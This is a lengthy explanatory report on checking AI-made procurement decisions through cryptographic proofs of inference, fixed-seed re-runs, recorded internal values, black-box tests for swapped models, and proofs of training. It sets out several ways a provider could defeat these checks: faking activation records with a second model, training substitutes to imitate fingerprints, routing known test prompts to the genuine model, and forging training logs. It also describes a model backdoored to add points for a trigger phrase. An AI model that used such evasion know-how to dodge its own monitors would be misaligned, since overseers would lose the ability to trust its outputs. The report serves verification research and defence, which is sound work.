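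### Why checking is cheaper than computing

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap round at a very large prime, as a clock does at twelve. A model's weights are fractions, so engineers choose a scale, say 0.01, and round each weight to a multiple of it. A weight of 0.3742 becomes 37, which stands for 0.37. Multiplying two such numbers changes the scale, so the program has to round again after each multiplication, and the proof has to cover that rounding too. The model's run is then a long series of operations on whole numbers, mostly multiplications of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers).

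If the road builder had to repeat every multiplication, it would need a computer as powerful as the ministry's. A test named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds avoids this. Suppose the matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The product AB has rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the prover claims that the last entry is 21.

The verifier picks a short list of numbers, r = (1, 1), and multiplies B by r, which gives (2, 6). It then multiplies A by the result and gets (14, 30). If the claimed product is right, multiplying it by r must give the same answer. The true product gives (14, 30), but the false one gives (14, 31), so the verifier catches the error without multiplying A by B.

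The test saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The test takes about 50 million, over a thousand times fewer.

The verifier must choose r at random, and only after the prover has fixed its answer. A prover that knew r would be (1, 1) could change the last row to (11, 19) and still pass, because that row also adds up to 30. With r = (1, 2), the changed row gives 49 instead of the correct 50. If the verifier picks each entry of r from a quintillion numbers, a wrong product has at most about one chance in a quintillion of passing.

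Freivalds' test is still unsuitable for the road builder, because it requires both matrices and one of them holds the secret weights. Li, Liang and Dong's *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models* describes the sum-check protocol as the core of most proof systems for machine learning. This protocol reduces the check to a single value from each matrix. The last entry of the product shows how. It is 3×0 + 4×5 = 20, calculated from the row (3, 4) and the column (0, 5).

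The prover replaces each pair of numbers with a straight line through them. The line 3 + x equals 3 when x is 0 and 4 when x is 1, and the line 5x equals 0 and 5 at the same points. Their product is the polynomial 15x + 5x². Its values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 20, which add up to the entry, 20. To claim 21, the prover has to send a polynomial whose two values add up to 21, such as 16x + 5x².

The verifier then picks a random number, say 7, and asks for the value of each line at that point. The values are 10 and 35, whose product is 350. The false polynomial gives 357 at 7, so the claim fails. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than two points, so a random number from a huge range will almost certainly expose a false one.

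With rows of 4,096 numbers, the protocol takes 12 rounds instead of one, because 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12. The verifier still needs only one value from each matrix at the end, so the ministry commits to the weights in a way that lets it reveal the value at one random point and prove that it belongs to the committed numbers. The other matrix holds the results of the previous layer, and the value needed from it becomes the next claim to check. The protocol works back through the model from the score to the tender, and the road builder never handles the results in between.

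Those single values would still leak a little information about the weights. To prevent this, the prover adds random masks that cancel out in the checks and keeps the values inside further commitments. This masking makes the proof zero-knowledge. The savings for the verifier come from the random tests and would exist without any secrecy.

### Tables, advice and a file to download

Besides matrix multiplications, a language model uses exponentials, divisions and square roots, which a proof system limited to addition and multiplication cannot compute directly. Earlier researchers imitated them with long chains of additions and multiplications, sometimes thousands for one operation. Qu and colleagues let the prover supply the answer as "advice" and then prove that it is correct. For example, the prover can show that the square root of 30, rounded down, is 5 by proving that 30 is at least 5²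 (25) and less than 6² (36).

For exponentials, the prover uses a public table that lists every possible rounded input with its output. It shows that each pair it used appears in the table, without revealing the pairs. It handles rounding steps with a similar look-up, which shows that a number lies within a certain range.

Until now the verifier has supplied random numbers during the proof, but the road builder may not complain until months later. The standard solution, the Fiat-Shamir transformation, derives each number from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, so the prover cannot compute the next number until it has fixed its earlier messages. The finished proof is a file that anyone can download and check at any time. In zkGPT the file is 101 kilobytes. Some competing methods cannot work this way and need gigabytes of traffic with each verifier, which would rule them out for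 a newspaper that wanted to check a year of awards.

Some proof systems also need a one-time setup, in which someone creates public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs, so a ministry that ran the setup alone could forge a proof for any later decision. The road builder should insist on a system that needs no secret setup, or on one where several independent parties run the setup together and it is secure as long as one of them is honest.

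### How fast the provers are

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the heavy computation needed to produce proofs among the field's main obstacles. Li and colleagues cite an early proof that took 90 hours for a single word from a model with 1.5 billion weights, and a later system that handled up to 13 billion weights in 1 to 15 minutes. Qu and colleagues then reported a proof for GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, in under 25 seconds on a server without GPUs, 185 times as fast as one of the best earlier systems.

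That figure covers only one token, according to Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) in *DeepProve*. They describe their system, built largely at the company Lagrange Labs, as the first to prove a complete answer efficiently. It proves that a finished answer is the model's correct output, which avoids much of the computation needed to reproduce the generation inside the proof. Checking the proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

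Two other projects have tried much larger models. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) converted DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model with 671 billion weights, into ZK-DeepSeek, a form that a proof system can handle. In August 2026, a start-up called Attestable announced that it had made such proofs practical and reported results for Google's Gemma 4 31B. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an analysis by the IT company noze, compares Attestable's announcement with its technical post and with other published figures.

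The last column of this table gives the time needed to prove a 500-token decision, assuming that the reported rate holds throughout.

| System | Model and number of weights | Reported speed | 500-token decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (Qu and colleagues) | GPT-2, 124 million to 1.5 billion depending on version | Under 25 seconds a token | Under 3.5 hours |
| A 2025 preprint cited by noze | Llama-3, 8 billion | 150 seconds a token on one processor core | About 21 hours |
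| DeepProve (Gailly and colleagues) | GPT-2, as above | About 174 tokens a minute | About 3 minutes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion depending on version | About 86 tokens a minute | About 6 minutes |
| Attestable, as reported by noze | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second on one H100 | About 9 seconds |
| ZK-DeepSeek (Wang) | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | Single components only | No measurement |

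The hardware differs from row to row, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from better mathematics. DeepProve's headline speed for Gemma 3 is also hard to interpret because it is reported without the model's size, and the largest version has a hundred times as many weights as the smallest.

Six minutes per decision would be practical for the tender office. Proving all 100,000 decisions would take one prover a little over a year, so two provers would keep up. Gailly and colleagues also spread the work over several machines and reached 1,855 tokens a minute. At that rate, proving a 500-token decision would take 16 seconds.

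The ministry can wait until a bidder complains to prove a decision, as long as it commits to each tender and score at the time and keeps the inputs. A thousand complaints a year would take a single prover about four days. Qu and colleagues suggest that regulators query a service anonymously and penalise a provider that fails to prove its answers. A ministry that failed to produce a proof would probably say it had lost the data, so procurement law would have to treat a missing proof as a breach.

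The main difficulty is the size of the models that a government would need. GPT-2 can take in only 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, and couldn't be trusted to compare bids for a motorway. Proving each token takes more computation with a larger model, and a long tender adds thousands of input tokens that the proof must also cover. The leading AI companies don't disclose how large their models are, but DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has more than 400 times as many weights as the largest GPT-2.

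ZK-DeepSeek does not yet close that gap. Wang describes it as a fully verifiable model, but timed only some of its components, on a workstation. Proving one matrix multiplication took almost 57 hours (204,138 seconds). An ordinary processor can do the multiplication itself, about 88 million elementary products, in well under a second. Proving one softmax step, which turns scores into proportions, took 11 hours. A complete run has many such operations in every layer.

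The part of the proof that concerns the weights took about 95% of the 57 hours, and Wang says the prover can reuse it for later inputs. Reuse needs care, because the saved work depends on a random number, and a prover that knows the number before fixing its output can choose a false output that passes, as in the example with r = (1, 1). Wang also expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster. Checking each component already takes only about a third of a second, with proofs of 32 to 36 kilobytes.

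If Attestable's figures hold up, proofs might be fast enough for the ministry to use. A model with 31 billion weights could plausibly read a tender and apply a rubric. The figure of 53 tokens a second comes from a test on a sequence of 16,000 tokens. If the company counted every token in the sequence, a tender of that length would take about five minutes, and the ministry receives a tender about that often. noze reports that the proofs are 4 to 8 megabytes and take less than a second to check.

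Outsiders cannot yet confirm any of this, though. According to noze, Attestable calls the results "alpha", does not name its proof system, and had released nothing by 12 August that third parties could use to repeat the tests. Its claim about the system's security level cannot be checked either. The company had just raised $20 million, and Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports that it hopes to serve governments as well as companies. A ministry that wants to convince a suspicious bidder would need a proof system that independent cryptographers have had a chance to try to break.

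noze also found that published estimates of the overhead can be unreliable. A 2026 paper, *The Cost of Intelligence*, puts the cost of proving at around 1,000 times that of running the model, but its own timings for a small network, 0.6 seconds against 0.008, give a ratio of 75.

Another way to reduce the computation is to prove less of the model. *NANOZK* makes a separate proof for each layer, so that several machines can work at once, and offers a method for choosing the most important layers when proving all of them is impractical. Partial proof might satisfy a company that only wants to catch careless errors, but a dishonest ministry could alter the layers it expected to leave unproved. noze quotes the researchers as saying that full soundness requires checking every layer. It adds that they measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, and that their figure of 68 seconds for a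 layer as wide as those in the smallest GPT-2 is a projection.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) points to cheaper statistical checks, which accept a weaker guarantee in return for less computing.

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has now joined this work. Its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving that a committed model produced a given response, developed with cryptographers from universities and from firms that specialise in such proofs. Anthropic suggests that the proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Speeds in this field have improved by factors of a hundred within a few years, so the figures in the table may soon be out of date.

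### What rounding changes

The proof covers the rounded model, which differs slightly from the original. The ministry has to score tenders with the rounded model, because the original would produce some different outputs, which the ministry could not prove. Auditors also have to test the rounded model, just as they would have to test a model compressed to fit a TEE.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy this loses. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss, and *NANOZK* claims no measurable loss from its look-up tables. But *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss of numerical precision and the scale of modern models among the main difficulties. Wang had to approximate some values in DeepSeek-V3, less than 0.01% of the total, because they did not fit the range of the whole numbers used.

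Average accuracy is a fairly coarse measure for a tender office, because rounding could leave a model's average accuracy unchanged and still reverse the order of two nearly equal bids. The road builder lost by three points, and many contests are closer. Such a reversal is no more arbitrary than the results of any scoring system, as long as the ministry fixes the rounding before the bids arrive. If it could choose among several roundings afterwards, it could pick the one that favoured the cousin.

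Storing a model's weights as whole numbers takes up more space in some designs. ZK-DeepSeek takes up 2.5 terabytes, compared with 680 gigabytes for the original, because Wang stored the weights as 32-bit or 64-bit integers, while DeepSeek mostly used 8 or 16 bits. Attestable uses smaller integers, rounding its matrix multiplications to 8 bits, though it says it proves the non-linear steps in ordinary decimal-style arithmetic.

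Li and colleagues propose starting with models whose computations are easier to prove. In a ternary network, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, so multiplication becomes addition or subtraction, and the prover can skip the zeros. By their theoretical estimate, this could make proving up to 45 times as efficient. They cite research in which ternary models of up to 3.9 billion weights performed about as well as ordinary ones. A ministry that required provability when buying models could ask for a ternary one, and might accept somewhat weaker performance in exchange.

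Rounding to whole numbers also makes a model's output easier to reproduce. Ordinary computer arithmetic on fractions can give slightly different sums when the same numbers are added in a different order, so two machines running the same model on the same input may choose different words. Whole numbers give the same sum in any order, so a rounded model that always picks the most probable word should give the same score on every machine, which is the reproducibility that Kroll and colleagues want.

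### What a valid proof leaves open

The proof starts from the numbers that enter the model, so it doesn't cover the earlier steps of turning the road builder's PDF into text and dividing the text into tokens. If the ministry's software drops a page during those steps, the proof will still be valid, but for the shortened tender. The firm can catch this by running the conversion software on its own copy, as in Bicakci's design, or the ministry can extend the proof to cover the conversion, which takes more computation.

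A proof is no better than attestation at catching false information from elsewhere, such as the database entry for the three invented late bridges. It could show that the entry came from the official database on a certain day, if the keeper of the database had signed it. Engineers, and perhaps a court, would have to determine whether the bridges were late.

The ministry could also use model updates to rig a competition. It will want to replace its model from time to time, and each replacement needs a new commitment. If it can switch models during a competition, it can commit to several and use whichever favours the firm it prefers, while still producing a valid proof each time. The rules should therefore tie each competition to the commitment in force when it opened.

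Like an attestation report, a proof can be valid for a corrupt model. If the ministry trained its model to add six points for a certain phrase, the cousin's firm and the road builder will still receive valid proofs of their scores, 74 and 71. The technique that protects honest trade secrets also hides the weights from anyone who might look for the bias. Kroll and colleagues observe that even experts often struggle to predict an ordinary program's behaviour from its code, and there are theoretical limits to what any general method could establish.

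Proofs can still make other evidence more useful. Peng and colleagues describe verifiable testing, in which the prover shows that a committed model achieved a stated result on a declared set of test questions. Auditors could test the ministry's model on a thousand invented tenders, in pairs that differ only in the owner's name, and obtain a proof that the results came from the weights in the gazette. They would not need to see the weights or trust the ministry's hardware. At DeepProve's speed for Gemma 3, proofs for a thousand 500-token answers would take about four days. The test would still miss the corrupt model unless one of the invented tenders contained the phrase.

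## Re-running decisions and testing outputs

The most direct way to check the road builder's score is to run the model on its tender again and see whether it still gives 71. This requires no special chip or cryptographic proof, but someone outside the ministry must have the weights. If the ministry refuses to publish them, it could give a copy to an auditor the bidders trust. People without a copy can still test the model's answers statistically if the ministry lets them send it questions. Both methods take far less computation than proving every decision, but they give weaker evidence.

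### Why identical models disagree

An auditor who runs the same weights on the same tender may get different text, even if the model always picks the most probable word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model with that setting answered one question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits but still round, and the order in which they add depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling.

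The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two candidate words are almost tied. But once the model picks a different word, everything it writes afterwards builds on that word, so two honest runs can produce very different text. Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes this variation on a given type of chip, and the auditor can then require an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues expect most providers to keep using a mixture of chips and software, which makes exact matching impractical. A tender office with only a handful of machines could standardise them more easily.

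### Fixing the random numbers

A model that generates text partly at random first computes a score for each possible next token. A common method then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called the temperature controls the size of the random numbers. The numbers all come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce them.

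Suppose the model is about to write its verdict, and "71" has a score of 5.0 and "74" has 4.8. The seed adds 0.3 to the first score and 0.9 to the second, for totals of 5.3 and 5.7, so the model should write 74. If the ministry recorded 71, the gap of 0.4 needs explaining. In honest runs of a small Llama model on various chips, the gap exceeded 0.15 for only one or two tokens in a thousand.

The auditor can feed in the tender and the finished answer together and compute the scores at every position in one pass, without generating the text again. This typically handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generating does. More than 98% of tokens usually match exactly. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

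Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights. After 300 tokens, runs with weights compressed to 4 bits had a larger average gap than honest runs in more than 99.9% of random pairs. Compressing only the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The hardest change to detect was a slight rise in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1. With the larger model on mixed chips, the standard test ranked only 77% of such pairs correctly after 10,000 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the same chips and software as the provider solved that problem, and giving more weight to rare large gaps solved a similar one.

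A 500-token decision is therefore long enough to reveal a crude change, but the auditor may need to combine ten or twenty decisions to detect a subtle one. The combined result proves that something is wrong but doesn't show which bidder the change harmed.

The method adds no computing for the ministry, which only has to keep the seed and use a known procedure for choosing words. As with mathematical proofs, the seed must come from a public draw so that the ministry can't try several seeds and pick the result it wants.

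### Recording the model's internal values

The ministry could also save some of the numbers that the model computes while it writes. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method in which the provider records the largest values in the model's final layer and packs them into a code of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about four kilobytes for a 500-token decision. The auditor recomputes the values and compares them with the record. In the developers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

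*INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a model with the help of computers the project did not control, and used TOPLOC to check their work. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The project could save more time by checking only a random sample, since the computers' owners did not know which work it would check and lost their reward if their work failed the check.

Karvonen and colleagues found TOPLOC less reliable than its developers did. They say its single fixed threshold misses small changes such as compression. Their more basic objection is that the codes show only that a text and a set of internal values fit together. An official could write the road builder's rejection by hand, run it through the approved model, and save the values. The record would pass, although the model never generated those words. A fixed seed would expose this, because the auditor could see that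 the model should have generated different words. Their own method of recording internal values needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC and detects 4-bit compression from two tokens, but it also needs a fixed seed to rule out a handwritten answer.

In one earlier scheme, the auditor asked for internal values after receiving an answer, so a provider could answer its customers with a cheap model and run the promised one only for the auditor. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, requires the provider to commit to a record of these values when it answers. A sparse autoencoder translates the model's internal values into a long list of features, few of which are active at any moment. The provider puts the 32 strongest features at each position into a Merkle tree and publishes the tree's root with the answer. The auditor then chooses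 which positions to open and compare with reference values.

The test rejected all 17 substitutes Liu tried, including some fine-tuned (trained further) to imitate the promised model's features. It raised no false alarms in 112 honest runs of the smallest model. The promised models had 1.7 to 9 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the largest models. Recording the features added at most 2.1% to the running time when the machine handled 32 requests together, but 18.5% when it handled one at a time, as a tender office might.

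The provider can still get round this by answering with the substitute and running the promised model alongside to produce the record. Liu found that this costs about 97% as much as honest service, so a company would make almost no profit from cheating. But a ministry that wants to help the minister's cousin isn't trying to save money, and running a second model for a few tenders would cost it almost nothing.

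Some auditors may see the model only once, before it enters service, and afterwards see only its published text. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hidden mark for them to use. The auditor trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries of its reasoning favour a secret set of words, and later counts how often those words appear. A match verifies only the summary, so the ministry could attach a genuine summary to a score from another source.

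### Testing from outside

The road builder has neither the weights nor the ministry's records. Companies that rent AI models are in a similar position, since they pay for a named model and receive only text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might serve instead: a smaller model, a model from another family, or a compressed or fine-tuned version of the named one.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) showed that such differences were common. They compared answers from commercial services offering four Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights. In summer 2024, answers from 11 of the 31 services differed statistically from the reference. With about ten answers per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations. A difference doesn't prove fraud, since some providers compress models or add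 features to them, often without telling customers.

Newer tests need less text. Language models asked for a random number between 1 and 100 tend to favour particular numbers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max said 42 every time. Bruckner put ten such questions, in four languages, to 165 models for $34.44. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test could be set to wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, both error rates rose to 10.6%.

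A provider that swaps models only some of the time is harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test that prompts a model for short random strings and counts the answers that would be unusual for the promised model. When a substitute answered 30% of the time, IRIS detected it with 80 queries in 85% of trials on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of trials with no substitution. The 85% average leaves out 54 of the 272 pairs of models tested, because the two models were too alike or the promised model's answers had no distinctive pattern.

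*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary questions, but the auditor needs a copy of the promised model to judge how surprising each answer is. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which can make a whole batch of answers look more or less surprising. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature that best fits the batch, then counts the answers that still look odd. In 13 of 16 test settings, at least 69% of 200-question audits caught a provider that swapped 10% of its answers. The method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU.

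When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers, API-TAIL detected it in at most 7% of audits, even when the substitute supplied a quarter of the answers. This is worrying for the tender office because a ministry that wanted to rig its scoring would probably fine-tune the approved model slightly, and the result could be at least as similar to the original as the previous release was.

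Providers can also try to fool the tests. A provider could recognise published test questions and send them to the genuine model, so Bruckner suggests that auditors keep rewording the questions. A provider could instead train a substitute to imitate the promised model's fingerprint. Bruckner argues that imitating the promised model on all everyday questions would amount to running it, and so would save little money. But Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research in which a weaker model learned to pass fingerprint tests.

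Instead of imitating the genuine model, the ministry can more easily leave it on the public service, where it will pass every test, and score the cousin's tender with a different model on another machine. Outsiders can test only the model on the public service, so the road builder can't learn from their tests which model read its tender in June.

### A line added to the system prompt

The ministry could also keep the approved weights but add a line to the prompt favouring twelve named firms. An auditor's chance of detecting this depends largely on whether they re-run the actual tender with the published prompt.

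| Method | What the auditor needs | Would it notice the added line? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running with a fixed seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | Weights, tender, seed and published prompt | Yes, if the line changes the wording or score of a decision the auditor re-runs |
| Recorded internal values (TOPLOC) | Weights, tender and the ministry's record | Yes, unless the ministry produces the record afterwards with the published prompt |
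| Committed features (Liu) | The ministry's record and reference values | Unknown, because Liu's substitutes changed the model, not the prompt |
| One-word answers (Bruckner) | Access to the model and a trusted reference | Unlikely, because the questions have nothing to do with firms |
| Random strings (IRIS) | The same | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Surprising answers (API-TAIL) | Access to the model and a copy of the weights | Sometimes, but the test deliberately tolerates an ordinary default prompt |

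There is some evidence for the first and last rows. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered the same Llama model. Three diverged noticeably from the reference, and two of those were using an older system prompt and message format, which probably explained much of the difference. Another service openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests for swapped models and overridden settings across 16 models.

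These prompts affected every answer, but a line favouring twelve firms might have no visible effect until one of them submits a tender. Paired test tenders would reveal the line only if the outsider guessed the name of a favoured firm and the ministry processed the test tenders in the same way as real ones.

### Three decisions in 100,000

An auditor with the weights still has to decide how many tenders to re-run. Suppose the ministry has tampered with 1% of its 100,000 decisions and the auditor re-runs 300 chosen at random. The chance that none of the 300 was tampered with is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If a re-run always reveals tampering, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered decision. If a re-run reveals it only 70% of the time, that chance falls to about 88%.

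Now suppose the ministry tampers with only three decisions, all on large contracts for the cousin. The chance that 300 random re-runs include any of them is about 0.9%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would need to re-run about 63,000 decisions.

Outside tests also need more queries when substitution is rarer. In the best case for IRIS, where the substitute often gives answers that the genuine model almost never gives, halving the share of swapped answers doubles the number of queries needed. Where the two models are hard to tell apart, halving the share quadruples the number. Zhang, Zhang and Qin note that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* treats rare substitution as a reason to turn to trusted hardware instead.

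Random sampling works well against a supplier that cheats to save money, because it has to swap models in thousands of cases to make cheating worthwhile, and a few hundred checks will probably expose it. Sampling also catches accidental faults that affect many answers, such as the bug Karvonen and colleagues describe, which degraded the answers of Anthropic's models for weeks before the company noticed. But a ruler may need to tamper with only three contracts to get all he wants, and a few hundred checks will almost certainly miss them.

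The auditor could re-run every decision. If each tender takes 16,000 tokens to read and 500 to answer, a year's work comes to 1.65 billion tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. At three dollars, re-running the year's work would cost around $5,000, far less than a road.

False alarms are the harder problem. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest decisions, a complete re-run will produce about 1,000 false alarms mixed in with the three real cases. The auditor could investigate only the cases where the re-run changes the winner, but these would still include honest contests that were nearly tied. Procurement rules could prevent most false alarms by requiring the ministry to use software that gives identical results every time. An auditor with the same type of chip could then treat any mismatch as a breach. For offices that decide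 millions of benefit claims, a complete re-run would cost much more, and sampling may be the only realistic choice.

### Letting the losers choose

Losing bidders can often guide an auditor to rigged competitions better than random sampling can. If each competition has five bidders and at least one loser complains in each of the three rigged ones, the auditor can find all three by re-running fifteen tenders instead of 63,000.

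For this to work, the right to a re-run must cover the winner's tender too, because the ministry may have scored the road builder correctly and added six points to the cousin's firm. The auditor can check both scores without showing either firm the other's prices. The ministry must also have committed to every tender, prompt, seed and score before anyone complains. A small fee, refunded if the re-run produces a different score, would discourage firms from challenging every loss.

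Some bad decisions draw no complaint. Nobody complains if the cousin's firm was the only bidder, or if the losers had agreed among themselves who would win. A builder that depends on the ministry for most of its work may choose not to complain. In a benefits office, people wrongly refused may not know how to object, and people paid improperly have good reason to keep quiet. The auditor should add checks that the bidders don't control, such as re-running every competition that has a single bidder or a contract above a certain value. If the three rigged contracts are among the 500 largest, re-running those 500 competitions will cover all three. A few hundred random checks on the rest would still discourage routine cheating.

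Like attestation and proofs, a re-run can't reveal a bias that the ministry trained into the model before anyone approved it, because the auditor's copy has the same bias.

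## Records and proofs of training

If the ministry trained its model to favour the cousin's firm and only then published the hash of the weights, the model would pass every check described so far. The hash identifies the file but doesn't show how the ministry trained the model. A model trained on rigged examples would have a different hash from one trained on fair examples, but nobody could tell from the hashes which was which.

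A tender office would hardly train a model from nothing. It would more likely take a base model, which some company had already trained on a vast amount of general text, and fine-tune it for procurement. The specification could enter the model in several ways at this stage. The model could train on the document itself or on tenders that experts had scored by its rules. It could also practise on invented tenders and receive a reward whenever a grader judged that it had applied the rules correctly, which is a form of reinforcement learning. An outsider would need evidence about each ingredient:

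| Ingredient | In the tender office | How the ministry could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | A base model from an outside company | Start from a model that already favours certain firms |
| Documents | The specification and procurement law | Train on a version that nobody published |
| Examples | Past tenders with experts' scores | Raise the scores of tenders that contain a certain phrase |
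| Reward signal | A second model that grades the practice scores | Tell the grader to reward high scores for the cousin's firm |
| Settings and random numbers | The speed of learning and the order of the examples | Train many versions and keep the most convenient one |
| Final weights | The file whose hash is in the gazette | Train a little more after the recorded run ends |

A complete proof of training would show that the declared ingredients, and nothing else, produced the weights in the gazette. Researchers have used "proof of training" and similar phrases for several narrower claims.

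### Saved checkpoints and forged logs

Training is a long series of small steps. In each one, the software takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, and computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the error would rise if that weight rose. It then applies

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Anyone with the old weights, the batch and the settings can repeat the calculation.

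*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this into evidence. The trainer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals and records which examples it used between them. An auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the saved ones. The method was meant to settle who owns a stolen model and to check contractors who train part of a model for someone else. In both cases, the cheat wants to avoid doing the training. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from finished weights to a believable history takes at least as much computing as training does, so a thief would gain nothing by forging one.

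Because of GPU rounding, the auditor's result never matches the checkpoint exactly, so the auditor has to accept a small distance between them. To save work, Jia and colleagues also proposed checking only the largest updates in each pass through the data, where they expected forgeries to show. Forgers have exploited both the accepted distance and the selective checking.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack that exploits the auditor's tolerance. The thief invents a starting point near the stolen weights and divides the path between them into tiny steps, then alters the training examples so that training on them hardly changes the model. Suppose the auditor tolerates a distance of 0.1, each step in the log has a length of 0.01, and the auditor's re-run of a step moves the model by only 0.001. The logged and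 re-run weights are then at most 0.011 apart, so the forged log passes.

This attack worked only when the checkpoints were far apart and the tolerance was generous, and an auditor can require closer checkpoints and a tighter tolerance. But Fang and colleagues then built attacks that worked under many settings and took a fraction of the computation. One of them exploits the shortcut by including a few large, genuine updates, which the auditor will check, and falsifying the rest.

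They also found a better test, which compares the distance with the size of the moves. In the example, the distance is at least 0.009 while the smaller of the two moves is 0.001, so the log fails. This test stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove it would stop new ones. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust check of this kind without a better understanding of how deep learning optimises weights.

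Three years later, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, wrote that this vulnerability "has not been fixed yet". They also broke a newer kind of scheme, which checks only statistics of the training path. In their replacement, the verifier constructs artificial examples that would have produced the recorded path, trains new models on them, and awards ownership to the claimant whose examples give the most accurate models. That might settle an ownership dispute between two companies, but nobody disputes that the ministry trained its own model, and the road builder wants to know what the ministry trained it on.

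The ministry has also already paid for the training and can afford more, so a scheme that only makes forgery as expensive as honest training doesn't deter it.

### Tying the record to the data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) aim to catch this better-resourced forger. In their protocol, the trainer gives a trusted auditor the training data, code and checkpoints, and the auditor must be able to reject any false account of the data that a forger could feasibly compute.

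The protocol first takes away the trainer's freedom to choose the order of the examples. The trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes, adds a number of its own choosing, and hashes the result:

seed = H(H(example 1), H(example 2), …, H(last example), chosen number)

The seed determines the order of the examples and, for a model trained from scratch, the random starting weights. If the ministry changes one comma in one example, it gets a new seed and a completely different order. It can't train on a rigged dataset and later present a clean one, because the clean dataset would require an order that the model never followed.

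To find out the order in which the model trained on its examples, the auditor looks for signs of memorisation. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts a text. Choi and colleagues define memorisation of an example as the average loss on texts held back from training minus the loss on that example. If the held-back texts have an average loss of 3.0 and the example has a loss of 2.8, its memorisation is 0.2. In their experiments, memorisation jumped at the first checkpoint after the model trained on an example and then slowly faded. An auditor who samples 1% of the examples can check whether the jumps match the declared order. This takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

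The same measurements can expose a trainer that skipped some of its declared data. At a given checkpoint, the auditor finds the threshold that separates the 10% of held-back texts whose memorisation rose least from the rest. If the model trained on all the declared examples, very few of them should fall below that threshold. If 4% do, at most about 40% of the declared examples can have been skipped, because about 10% of skipped examples would fall below the threshold, and 10% of 40% is 4%.

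The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps. The auditor could detect two training runs spliced together, because the weights jumped at the join and the model showed no sign of having memorised the data supposedly used before that point. Fake checkpoints made by linear interpolation between two real ones lacked the usual pattern of memorisation.

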